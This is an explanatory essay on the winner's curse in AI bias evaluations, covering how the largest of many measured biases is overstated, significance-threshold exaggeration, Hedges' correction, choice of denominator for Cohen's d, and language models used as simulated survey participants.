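# Winner's curse in AI bias evaluation: why the largest bias found among many probes is usually overstated

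## Why the largest of many measured biases is usually too large

In statistics, the winner's curse is the tendency of an estimate to be too large when people report it because it was the largest or because it passed some threshold. Many AI evaluations test a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for dozens of possible faults and then highlight the worst one. That fault usually looks worst partly because the model has a real problem and partly because of luck in the sample of test questions, so its measured size usually overstates the real problem.

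### What a bias evaluation measures

Suppose an evaluator tests a model that screens job applications. The evaluator writes pairs of prompts, each containing a short CV and asking whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the applicant's gender. Across several hundred pairs, the model invites 54% of the women and 51% of the men, so the measured effect is 3 percentage points in favour of women.

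A set of paired prompts like this is a probe, or one test of a model. Gender is the axis, the dimension on which the evaluator reports the result. A suite of probes can cover many axes, such as religion, age and nationality, as well as failings like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. If the evaluator singles out one result because it is the most extreme, that result is the headline effect.

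The 3 points are only an estimate. Different CVs would have produced a somewhat different number, and the true effect is what we would measure with an unlimited supply of such prompts. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect that comes from sampling. With 625 pairs, if the model gives the two applicants different answers in a quarter of them, the standard error is about 2 points. Halving it takes four times as many pairs.

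The word "bias" has two unrelated meanings here. Model bias is a systematic shift in a model's behaviour caused by an attribute of the input, such as an applicant's gender. Statistical bias is the gap between an estimator's average value and the true quantity, so a measurement can have no statistical bias and still show a large model bias.

### Forty axes, one headline

Suppose a suite measures forty axes, and the sign of each effect shows which of two groups the model favours. The true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of the axes have a true effect between −2 and +2, and about two of the forty lie beyond 4 points in either direction. Each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors on different axes are independent. In this invented example, the noise is as large as the real differences between axes.

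Each of the forty estimates is statistically unbiased on its own. But the largest positive estimate averages about 6.1 points, while the true effect on that axis averages about 3.1. The exaggeration factor, which is the average size of the selected estimates divided by the true effect, is therefore about 2. The largest positive true effect averages only 4.3 points, so the largest estimate is on average bigger than any model bias in the suite.

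Suppose one axis has a true effect of 5 points and an error of −1, and another has a true effect of 3 and an error of +3. The evaluator measures 4 and 6, and leads with the 6. Ranking axes by their measured effects favours those where the true effect and the error are both large and positive. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give the formula for how much of an estimate is error when true effects and errors both follow bell curves. If the two curves have equal spread, half of each estimate is error, on average. This applies to every axis in the suite, so the expected error is greatest for the largest estimate, at 3 points for an estimate of 6.

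A fresh re-measurement tests the selected axis again, on the same model, with new prompts that played no part in selecting it. The result would average 3.1 points and fall below the first result nearly nine times in ten. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of a result picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. The model has not changed, but the first error was probably large and positive, since that helped to put the axis on top, whereas the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. The prompts have to be new because the old ones would reproduce much of the original error.

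A developer who measures 6.1 points, adjusts the model's training, and then measures 3.1 on the same axis may believe that the adjustment halved the bias, when it may have done nothing. Rerunning the whole suite and taking the largest new estimate doesn't check this either, because the largest of the forty new estimates will again average 6.1 points, often on a different axis.

Geneticists have made such second measurements on a large scale. In a genome-wide association study, they test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for a link with a disease and then follow up the strongest. *The projack*, a paper on correcting for this kind of ranking, uses a psoriasis study that compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 healthy people on some 480,000 variants. A replication with 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls tested ten of the most significant variants again. All ten associations were weaker in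 the replication, though the one that was initially largest shrank comparatively little.

The winner's curse is worst when the true effect is small relative to the noise, and a very large effect mostly holds up when it is measured again. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* shows this in data on body mass index from UK Biobank, a large British health database. The researchers split the data at random 100 times and recorded the splits in which each genetic variant passed the usual significance threshold for genetic studies. Some associations were up to five times larger in the splits where the variant passed than their average across all splits. For variants with overwhelming evidence in at least one split, the inflation stayed below 25%. The winner's curse would do little to inflate a headline effect of 30 points with a standard error of 2.

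### A false positive is a different mistake

Overstating the size of a real effect is a different error from a false positive, which reports an effect where none exists. People often confuse the two, and hear "the top result is partly luck" as "the top result may not be real".

In the forty-axis example, no true effect is exactly zero, so strictly speaking there can be no false positives. The headline axis has a true effect in the reported direction in about 97 of every 100 such suites. An evaluator who reports that the model is biased in that direction on this axis is therefore nearly always right, but one who also reports the bias as 6 points is usually far off on its size.

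Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, ask how often a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign and by what factor it overstates the effect, rather than how often a study finds an effect that isn't there or misses one that is. By the usual convention, an estimate is significant if it lies about two standard errors or more from zero. Their main example is a published claim that the most attractive parents have more daughters. The study reported 56% girls against 48%, a difference of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3. Other research on sex ratios indicates that even a true difference of 1 point would be implausibly large. If the true difference were 1 point, a study of this size could reach significance only with an estimate of more than 6.5 points in either direction. Significant estimates would overstate the true difference by a factor of 8 on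 average, and about one in five would have the wrong sign.

The same arithmetic applies to a single axis in the suite. Suppose the true effect is 2 points and the standard error is also 2. By Gelman and Carlin's figures, the estimate has a 17% chance of reaching significance, and to do so it must be at least 3.9 points in either direction, nearly double the size of the true effect. Better measurement removes most of this exaggeration. When the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives a study an 80% chance of detecting it, Gelman and Carlin put the exaggeration factor at only 1.12.

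Standard hypothesis testing does not reveal this exaggeration. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) reports that in one of its simulated examples the exaggeration reaches 550%, yet the usual framework of error rates would still count the result as correct, because an effect exists and the test detected it. A reader deciding whether to worry about a model, or which fault to fix first, also needs to know how large the effect is.

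### From oil leases to leaderboards

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, set out to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, credits them with coining the term. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells their explanation. Several companies estimate the oil under the same tract, and their estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued, even when their geologists are competent.

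Researchers disagree about how much the winner's curse hurt oil companies. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss. He also cites another, with different assumptions about prices and interest, that found profits, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. The classroom evidence is clearer. In 48 auctions of jars worth $8 each, business students guessed $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01. A measuring procedure can therefore underestimate on average and still produce a largest estimate that is too high.

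Thaler distinguishes a harsher version of the curse, in which winners lose money, from a milder one, in which they may still profit but by less than they estimated. The milder version applies to bias evaluations. According to *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, the curse gets worse with more uncertainty about the item's value and with more competing bidders. In a suite of probes, the standard error corresponds to that uncertainty, and the number of axes corresponds to the number of bidders.

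Genetics has the same problem and borrowed the name for it. Following earlier work in that field, Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, distinguish two practices that inflate estimates. One is ranking many variants and looking at the top ones, and the other is keeping only the variants that pass a strict threshold. The forty-axis example involves ranking but no threshold.

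Unlike bidders at an auction, who all estimate the same quantity, the forty-axis suite estimates forty different ones. Its closest parallel is in decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain payoffs. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) treated this more general case and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no single estimate is statistically biased. For example, if three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

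The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the paper first suggested. In a *Correction* to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original figures to an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had printed. At three standard errors apart, it falls to 0.07.

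Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that choosing the top option can be a good decision even when the forecast attached to it is too optimistic. An evaluator with time to investigate only one of forty axes, all measured equally well, should choose the one with the largest estimate, but it would be a mistake to quote that estimate as the size of the model's bias.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) apply the winner's curse to AI leaderboards, where the "winner" is the language model with the highest score on a benchmark. They note that keeping the test questions private, a common defence against developers who tune their models to a public test, does not prevent the winner's score from being inflated, because the inflation comes from sampling noise. The same applies to a bias suite that an evaluator keeps secret.

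### Who does the selecting

So far one evaluator has picked one result from one suite. This is the least harmful case because all forty estimates are in one place. If the evaluator publishes them, readers can see how many estimates the headline effect was chosen from and discount it accordingly.

Authors and journals also select results, usually with a threshold. Van Zwet and Cator trace this practice to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1926 recommended ignoring results that fall short of the 5% significance level. They plot more than a million results from the medical literature of 1976 to 2019, each divided by its standard error, and find a striking shortage of values between −2 and 2, where the insignificant results should be. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a clinical trial of median statistical power that reaches significance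 can be expected to overstate its effect by a factor of 2.9. Readers cannot easily correct for this because the results that would show how much selection took place are unpublished. They have the same problem when a research group tests a model on forty axes and writes a paper about only the three significant ones.

News coverage can add another round of selection. Suppose that ten groups each run a forty-axis suite with the properties described above, each group announces its largest positive effect, and a newspaper reports the most alarming of the ten. The newspaper's figure is then the largest of 400 estimates. It averages about 8.4 points, while the true effect averages about 4.2. The overstatement has grown from 3 points to more than 4, even though no group measured less carefully. Each group could truthfully say that it tested forty axes, and a reader of the article would have no way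 of learning that the figure was selected from 400 estimates.

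## How large the overstatement is: the mathematics of picking the maximum

The overstatement is easiest to calculate for a model with no bias. Suppose the true effect is zero on all forty axes, and each measurement still has a standard error of 2 points. Every estimate is then pure error, so the headline effect is the largest of forty errors.

### The largest of many errors

Dividing each error by the standard error turns it into a draw from the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw falls below x. For k independent draws, the probability that all of them fall below x is Φ(x)^k, which is also the probability that the largest one does. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging x over that density gives the expected maximum:

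expected maximum = ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The integral has no general closed formula but is easy to compute. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives values, in standard errors, of 1.54 for 10 draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.16 for 40, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. With forty probes and a standard error of 2 points, the unbiased model's headline effect therefore averages 2.16 × 2, or 4.3 points. If all forty true effects were 3 points instead of zero, the headline effect would average 7.3 points and the overstatement would still be 4.3.

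Textbooks often replace the integral with a simple upper bound, √(2 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm. If M is the largest draw and t is any positive number, then e^(tM) is one of the k values e^(tZ), where Z stands for each draw in turn, so it can't exceed their sum. Each e^(tZ) averages e^(t²/2), so e^(tM) averages at most k·e^(t²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, e raised to t times the average of M is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of M is at most (ln k)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k).

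For forty axes the bound is 2.72 standard errors, about a quarter more than the true figure of 2.16. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) urge people to stop using the bound as an approximation, because even for a billion draws it is too high (6.44, when the true figure is 6.09). For k draws, they recommend instead the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/k. For 50 draws this gives 2.28, close to the exact 2.25.

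The expected maximum rises slowly with the number of axes, by only 63% from 10 axes to 100. The sample size has a more direct effect, because the standard error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) treats the parallel case of equally good models taking the same test. The inflation in the winner's total score grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the inflation in its average score shrinks in inverse proportion to that square root.

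These two effects combine when the total number of prompt pairs is fixed. With 25,000 pairs, 40 axes get 625 each, and the unbiased model's headline averages 4.3 points. Spreading the same pairs over 100 axes raises the standard error to 3.2 points and the average headline to 7.9 points. With only 10 axes, the standard error is 1 point and the headline averages 1.5 points. Most of the increase from adding axes comes from measuring each one less precisely.

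### When the true effects differ

In a real suite, some axes have larger true effects than others, and the ranking partly reflects this. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error in the suite, so the average overstatement is largest when all the true effects are equal. For forty axes with a standard error of 2 points, that maximum is 4.3 points. The actual overstatement depends on how the spread of the true effects compares with the noise.

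Let τ² be the variance of the true effects across axes and σ² the variance of the errors. An estimate is a true effect plus an independent error, so its variance is τ² + σ². If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the average true effect for a given estimate lies on a straight line through zero. The slope of that line is the covariance of the true effect and the estimate, divided by the variance of the estimate. The error is unrelated to the true effect, so the covariance is just τ², and

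expected true effect = τ²/(τ² + σ²) × estimate.

In the forty-axis example τ and σ are both 2, so the ratio is one half. The estimates have a standard deviation of √8, about 2.83 points, so the largest of the forty is on average 2.16 × 2.83 = 6.1 points. Half of that is 3.1 points, which gives the two averages quoted earlier.

The ratio is no lower for an axis that came first out of forty. The other 39 estimates contain no information about this axis's true effect, so once its own estimate is known, its rank adds nothing. The same ratio holds for the third-largest estimate, or for every estimate above some threshold. The exaggeration factor, 1 + σ²/τ², therefore does not depend on the number of axes. It is 2 for both one group's forty estimates and the newspaper's 400.

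This table shows how the forty-axis suite's results change with the number of prompts. All figures except the factor are averages in percentage points.

| Pairs per axis | Standard error | Headline effect | True effect on that axis | Overstatement | Exaggeration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 4 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 5 |
| 625 | 2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
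| 10,000 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 1.06 |

The least precise suite has the largest headline bias, and it is for an axis on which the model has relatively little bias. Adding prompts also reduces the overstatement more here than when all the true effects are equal. Going from 156 to 625 pairs divides it by 2.5, and going from 2,500 to 10,000 divides it by 3.7. More prompts shrink the errors and also make it less likely that an axis will rank above one with a larger true effect by chance.

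The ratio depends on the bell-curve assumption. Suppose 90% of axes have no true effect and the other 10% have one of 6.3 points, equally often in either direction. The standard deviation of the true effects is still 2 points, but an estimate of 6.1 corresponds to an average true effect of 5.4, because noise alone seldom produces so large an estimate. An estimate of 4 corresponds to an average of 1.1, whereas the bell-curve formula would give 2. An evaluator who expects a few serious faults among many trivial ones should therefore discount a very large result less than the formula implies and discount a moderate one more. Shrinkage estimators address the separate problem of estimating τ² from the suite itself.

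### Correlated, noisy and outlying axes

So far the errors on different axes have been independent, with equal variance. In practice they are often correlated, for instance when every probe uses the same CVs. Suppose every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Each error then has a part shared by all the axes, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all the estimates equally, so it doesn't affect which axis has the largest estimate, and it averages zero over many suites. Only the separate parts inflate the largest estimate on average, so when the true effects are equal, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

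With ρ = 0.5, the unbiased model's average headline falls from 4.3 points to 3.1, about what ten independent axes would produce. In the suite with real differences, the average overstatement falls from 3.1 points to 1.8. De la Pena and colleagues show that for bell-curve errors, the square-root rule relating inflation to sample size holds whatever the correlations. The upper bound of √(2 ln k) also holds, because its derivation doesn't assume that the draws are independent. Although correlation lowers the average overstatement, the shared error is still present in any single suite, where it typically moves the headline by about 1.4 points in either direction.

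Unequal standard errors increase the overstatement, because the noisiest axes tend to rank highest. Suppose an evaluator has 2,500 pairs for each of twenty axes but only 156 for each of another twenty, perhaps because those concern small groups for which realistic CVs are scarce. The standard errors are 1 and 4 points respectively, and the true effects have the same spread in both halves. The largest estimate then comes from the noisy half about 95% of the time. It averages 8.4 points, while the true effect on the same axis averages only 1.8. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model treats small groups worst, because their estimates are noisier.

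The overstatement nearly disappears when one axis has a much larger true effect than the rest. If one of the forty axes has a true effect of 12 points and the others are as before, it ranks first about 99 times in 100, and the average overstatement of the headline figure is less than a tenth of a point. Random error changes this axis's estimate but rarely its rank, so the estimate is reported almost as often when it is too low as when it is too high.

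Evaluators usually care about bias in either direction, so they pick the estimate furthest from zero. A large error in either direction can then cause an axis to be picked. The approximation in *Extreme Value Theory 3* for the largest absolute value among k draws is the same as its approximation for the largest signed value among 2k. Choosing by absolute size from forty axes is therefore much like choosing the largest positive estimate from eighty. This raises the average headline figure from 6.1 points to 6.9, and the overstatement from 3.1 to 3.4.

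Taking absolute values inflates estimates of bias even when nobody selects the largest one. Van Zwet and Cator show that if the true effect is zero, the absolute value of the estimate averages 0.8 standard errors. In the forty-axis suite, the true effects average 1.6 points in absolute value and the estimates average 2.3, so an evaluator who reported the average size of the bias across all forty axes would overstate it by 41%.

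### Selection by a significance threshold

Some evaluators report every axis that passes a significance test. Suppose an axis has a true effect of θ standard errors, with θ positive. Its estimate, in the same units, is θ plus a draw from the standard normal distribution. At the usual 5% level, the estimate passes if it is more than c = 1.96 from zero in either direction.

Consider first only the estimates that pass on the positive side. They average

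θ + φ(c − θ) / (1 − Φ(c − θ)).

The second term is the average error among these estimates. Its denominator is the probability of passing, so the term is large when passing is unlikely. For a true effect of one standard error, the term is 0.252/0.169, or 1.49, so the estimates that pass average 2.49 standard errors, about 2.5 times the true effect. Van Zwet and Cator derive the full formula, which also counts the size of estimates that pass on the negative side and gives almost the same answer here.

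The next table applies the full formula to single axes measured with a standard error of 2 points.

| True effect (points) | Chance of passing | Average size of estimates that pass | Exaggeration factor | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 4 | 52% | 5.5 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 98% | 8.1 | 1.01 | under 0.1% |

The first three rows have nearly the same average estimate, although the true effect quadruples. After the test removes the small estimates, it is hard to tell from the rest whether the true effect is 1 point or 4. Geneticists found something similar when they searched the genome for regions linked to a trait. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (Zöllner and Pritchard, 2007) cites earlier work showing that in weak studies the estimated effect of a significant region is almost uncorrelated with the true effect.

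Gelman and Carlin call an overstatement of an effect's size a Type M (magnitude) error, and a significant estimate in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Overstatement starts to matter when the chance of reaching significance is below about 50%, while wrong signs become common only when it is below about 10%.

One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls move so little during a campaign that they considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a statistically significant result from such a study would overstate it by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

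Calculating a study's chance of detecting an effect requires an effect size from outside the study, because the study's own significant estimate is likely to be too large. Suppose an evaluator measures a true effect of 2 points with a standard error of 2 and gets a significant estimate of 5.0, the average for such results. If the evaluator treats 5.0 as the true effect, the calculated chance of detecting it is about 70%, and the evaluation looks well designed. The real chance was 17%. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, describes how this error misleads whole fields. Researchers plan new studies around inflated published effects and believe they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect when the real chance may be nearer 6%.

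Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. A 95% interval should contain the true effect in 95% of studies, but only if nobody selects among the studies. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when an estimate has a 50% or lower chance of reaching significance, the intervals around significant estimates contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. The figure is 84% for a true effect of one standard error and 60% for half a standard error. Ranking the estimates and reporting the largest also lowers this percentage. In the forty-axis example, the headline estimate of 6.1 points has an interval from 2.2 to 10.0, and such intervals contain the true effect about 73% of the time.

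They also prove that the exaggeration factor always falls as the chance of passing the threshold rises, which earlier researchers had shown only by simulation, and that a stricter threshold always increases the factor. Corrections for multiple comparisons therefore increase exaggeration when they tighten the threshold to guard against false positives. According to *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases*, the problem is especially relevant to genome-wide studies, which usually combine weak effects with very strict thresholds.

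Genetics also offers a way to check the theory against real research. Zöllner and Pritchard cite a review of 301 studies of 25 suspected links between genes and diseases. For 24 of the 25 links, the first study reported a stronger effect than later studies did. The later studies supported only 11 of the links, so the drop in strength reflects false positives as well as overstated real effects.

Their own method works backwards from the threshold formula to find the true effect that best explains an estimate that has passed the threshold. For each possible true effect, they divide the probability of the observed data by the probability of getting a significant result. Small true effects rarely produce significant results, so dividing by that low probability raises their scores relative to larger effects. For a probe with a standard error of 2 points, this method would reduce a barely significant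 estimate of 4 points to 1.0. It would reduce 5 to 2.3, but leave 8 almost unchanged at 7.9.

In their simulations, uncorrected estimates were 20% too high on average, and the correction removed most of this excess. But the corrected estimates were slightly too low, and in weak studies they varied more than the uncorrected ones. *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies* (Zhong and Prentice, 2008) also found that selection can severely inflate the reported strength of a link, and proposed other corrected estimates and intervals.

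Researchers often apply a ranking and a threshold together. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, point out that genome studies report only the top-ranking links, and only if these are also significant. They state that no statistically unbiased estimate exists for results selected this way unless researchers collect new data. In the forty-axis suite, the threshold adds little to the ranking because the largest positive estimate is significant about 97% of the time. But an evaluator who reported every significant axis would list six or seven, with an average estimated size of 5.2 points and an average true effect of 2.6 points in the reported direction.

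The overstatement can also lead evaluators to make a follow-up study too small. Suppose an evaluator plans to re-measure a headline effect of 6.1 points with fresh data and wants an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true effect is 6.1, about 530 pairs of prompts are enough. If the true effect is 3.1, that sample has only about a 30% chance of reaching significance, and the evaluator would need roughly 2,000 pairs. The smaller study would probably miss a real bias, and readers might wrongly conclude that the original result was a false positive.

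## Small samples and standardised effects: Cohen's d and Hedges' correction

The effects in the forty-axis example are differences in percentage points. Many evaluations use ratings or word choices instead. To compare results on different scales, researchers divide each difference by a measure of spread. The most common standardised effect is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For the 3-point gap in interview invitations described earlier, each decision counts as 1 or 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so d is only 0.06.

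Dividing by the standard deviation to get Cohen's d slightly overstates the effect when samples are small, and Hedges' correction adjusts for this. The result also depends on which standard deviation the evaluator uses, and with language models that choice can change d far more than the correction does.

### Why d is too large in small samples

The pooled standard deviation, s, combines the variances of the two groups:

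s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within each group. On average, s² equals the true variance. But d divides by s, and underestimating s raises d more than overestimating s by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the true difference and the true standard deviation are both 1, and s is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The two values of d are then 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04 instead of 1.

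Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, worked out the exact size of this error for scores that follow bell curves with equal spread. For such data the difference between the means is independent of s, so the average of d is the true difference multiplied by the average of 1/s. If δ is the true standardised effect, then d averages δ/c(m), where

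c(m) = Γ(m/2) / [√(m/2) × Γ((m − 1)/2)].

Here m is the degrees of freedom, n₁ + n₂ − 2, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. StatsDirect's *Effect Size Meta-analysis*, a help page for statistical software, labels the same factor J(m). Multiplying d by c(m) removes the statistical bias. Most researchers now call the result Hedges' g, although Hedges used g for the uncorrected ratio.

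A simpler formula is accurate enough for nearly all purposes:

c(m) ≈ 1 − 3/(4m − 1)

The approximation is off by about 0.007 when m is 2 and by only 0.0003 when m is 10. With 5, 10 and 20 observations per group, m is 8, 18 and 38, and the correction factor is 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98. An uncorrected d therefore overstates a true effect by 11%, 4% and 2% on average. Because the factor is below one, the correction also reduces the estimate's variance. Hedges proves that when the groups are equal in size, no other statistically unbiased estimator has a lower variance.

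Averaging many small experiments does not remove the error. In one of his examples, each experiment has five people per group and takes its standard deviation from the control group alone, so m is 4. Such experiments overstate the effect by about 25% on average, and so does the mean of a thousand of them. An evaluator who pools hundreds of small probes has the same problem and should correct each d before averaging.

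### The correction barely changes the headline

Suppose a model has no true effect on any of forty axes, and on each axis the evaluator compares ten independent responses with ten others. The standard error of d is about √(2/10), or 0.45. The largest of forty errors averages 2.16 standard errors, so the largest d averages about 0.97. Multiplying by Hedges' factor of 0.96 lowers this to 0.93.

Those two figures assume that the standard deviation is known. In practice the evaluator estimates it separately for each axis, and an axis whose standard deviation is underestimated is more likely to rank first. Allowing for this raises the averages to 1.06 before Hedges' correction and 1.02 after it. Both count as large effects by the usual convention, even though the model is unbiased.

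The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, with the standard deviation estimated from the data.

| Responses per group | Hedges' factor | Largest d among forty null axes | Largest d after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Hedges' correction correctly adjusts for the small-sample error in d on a single axis, but not for the overstatement that comes from selecting the largest d among many. If an axis has no true effect, its d already averages zero without the correction. The correction factor is also the same for every axis with the same number of responses, so it cannot change which of those axes ranks first. When all true effects are zero, going from 10 to 100 responses per group reduces the largest d by about 70%, whereas applying the correction at 10 responses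 per group reduces it by 4%.

### Which spread goes in the denominator

Cohen's d comes from research on people. Hedges assumes that the spread within each group reflects stable differences between subjects, and treats random measurement error as a nuisance that makes d too small. A d of 0.5 then means that the groups differ by half the typical variation between people.

When an evaluator sends one prompt to a model many times, the responses vary only because the model picks its words partly at random, and on many questions they hardly vary at all. There are no different subjects, so the denominator of d, s, reflects only what Hedges would call measurement error. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, makes s even smaller. If the responses within each group are identical, s is zero and d has no finite value, even if the difference between the groups is trivial.

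Suppose an evaluator has six CVs, each in a female and a male version, and asks a model to rate every version ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. Repeated ratings of the same version have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average ratings are as follows.

| CV | Rating as a woman | Rating as a man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | +8 |
| 2 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 3 | 64 | 60 | +4 |
| 4 | 62 | 65 | −3 |
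| 5 | 80 | 75 | +5 |
| 6 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

Women score 2 points higher on average. The size of d depends on what the evaluator divides those 2 points by.

| Spread used as the denominator | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|
| Between the ratings of different CVs | 16.0 | 0.13 |
| Between the six differences | 4.3 | 0.46 |
| Between repeated ratings of the same version | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The same data therefore give an effect that is negligible, medium or enormous. An evaluator who tested only the first CV would report a d of 8, and one who tested only the fourth, a d of 3 in favour of men. Hedges' correction for six CVs per group would change the first row of the table by 8%, but changing the denominator multiplies d by 16.

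Each of these denominators suits some purpose. The first compares the gender gap with the differences between applicants, which is closest to the original meaning of d. The second shows how consistent the gap is from one CV to another. The third compares the gap with the model's own randomness, so it is little help in judging how much gender matters to applicants. If a report gives only "d = 2.0", readers can't tell which denominator it used, but they can understand "2 points out of 100" without knowing this.

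The choice also affects which axis is reported as having the largest bias. Suppose the model gives women 1 extra point on one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and older applicants 10 fewer points on another, with a standard deviation of 20. The first axis ranks higher by d, at 2.0 against 0.5, although the effect on the second is ten times larger in points. Across forty axes, ranking by d tends to place higher those on which the model's answers vary least.

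### Repeated responses are not new subjects

Repeated sampling also makes the standard error too small. In the CV example, the evaluator has sixty ratings of women and sixty of men, but from only six CVs. If the evaluator treats the sixty paired differences as independent, their average is 3.7 standard errors from zero, which looks conclusive. A hundred ratings per version instead of ten would raise this to almost 12 without adding any CVs.

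The analysis should use one difference per CV. The average is still 2 points, but its standard error is now 1.8, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 6.6 points. The six CVs do not show whether the model favours women, men or neither. More ratings of the same CVs would not narrow the interval much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between CVs.

Repeating the measurement with the same prompts would not expose the mistake. If the evaluator picks the first CV because it has the largest gap and runs it again, the gap will again be close to 8 points, because the model really does respond to that text this way. Only new CVs can show whether the gap also reflects how the model treats women in general.

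Prompts seem to matter a great deal. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reviews attempts to replace human survey respondents with language models. It cites work in which small changes to a prompt's format dramatically altered how well the models matched people. It also cites work in which researchers reworded moral scenarios so that the meaning changed but the text looked similar. People changed their judgments, while the models gave nearly identical ratings. Models can therefore react strongly to irrelevant features of a prompt and weakly to relevant ones, and a researcher who collected ten responses to one wording would see neither problem.

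When the question is how a model treats a whole class of inputs, the prompt is usually the right unit of analysis, and the sample size is the number of different prompts. If those prompts all come from a few templates, the number of templates may matter more. The response is the right unit only when the question concerns a single fixed prompt, such as one a company uses in its product.

### Exaggerated effects in simulated people

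Social scientists have begun to run experiments on language models in place of human participants, so effect sizes in the two can be compared directly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In the largest comparison, Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published studies with models. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Both that project and another covering 70 survey experiments found that models overestimate the size of human effects.

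Simulated participants often answer more alike than real ones, and a narrow spread would produce this pattern even if the average shift were about right. The comparisons above don't establish that as the cause. The experimental treatment may also shift a model's answers too much, perhaps because the model has inferred what the study is about. An evaluator can separate these explanations by comparing the raw differences and standard deviations for humans and models, not just d.

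The exaggeration varies widely between models. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. For each human rating, they gave a model a description of the person and the same headline and label, then asked it for a rating from 0 to 10. They set the temperature to zero and took one response per prompt, so the spread came from different people and headlines, not from repeated sampling.

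The effect of the labels, measured by partial eta-squared (roughly the share of the remaining variation that the treatment explains), was 0.003 for the human participants (d of about 0.11), 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (0.09), 0.001 for Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (0.06) and 0.168 for Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion (0.90). The d values assume two groups of similar size. A researcher who used only Llama would have reported a large effect where people show a tiny one, and one who used only Gemma would have understated the human effect. Inflation is therefore common in simulated participants but not universal, and no single correction factor could remove it.

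### The word-embedding test and its different d

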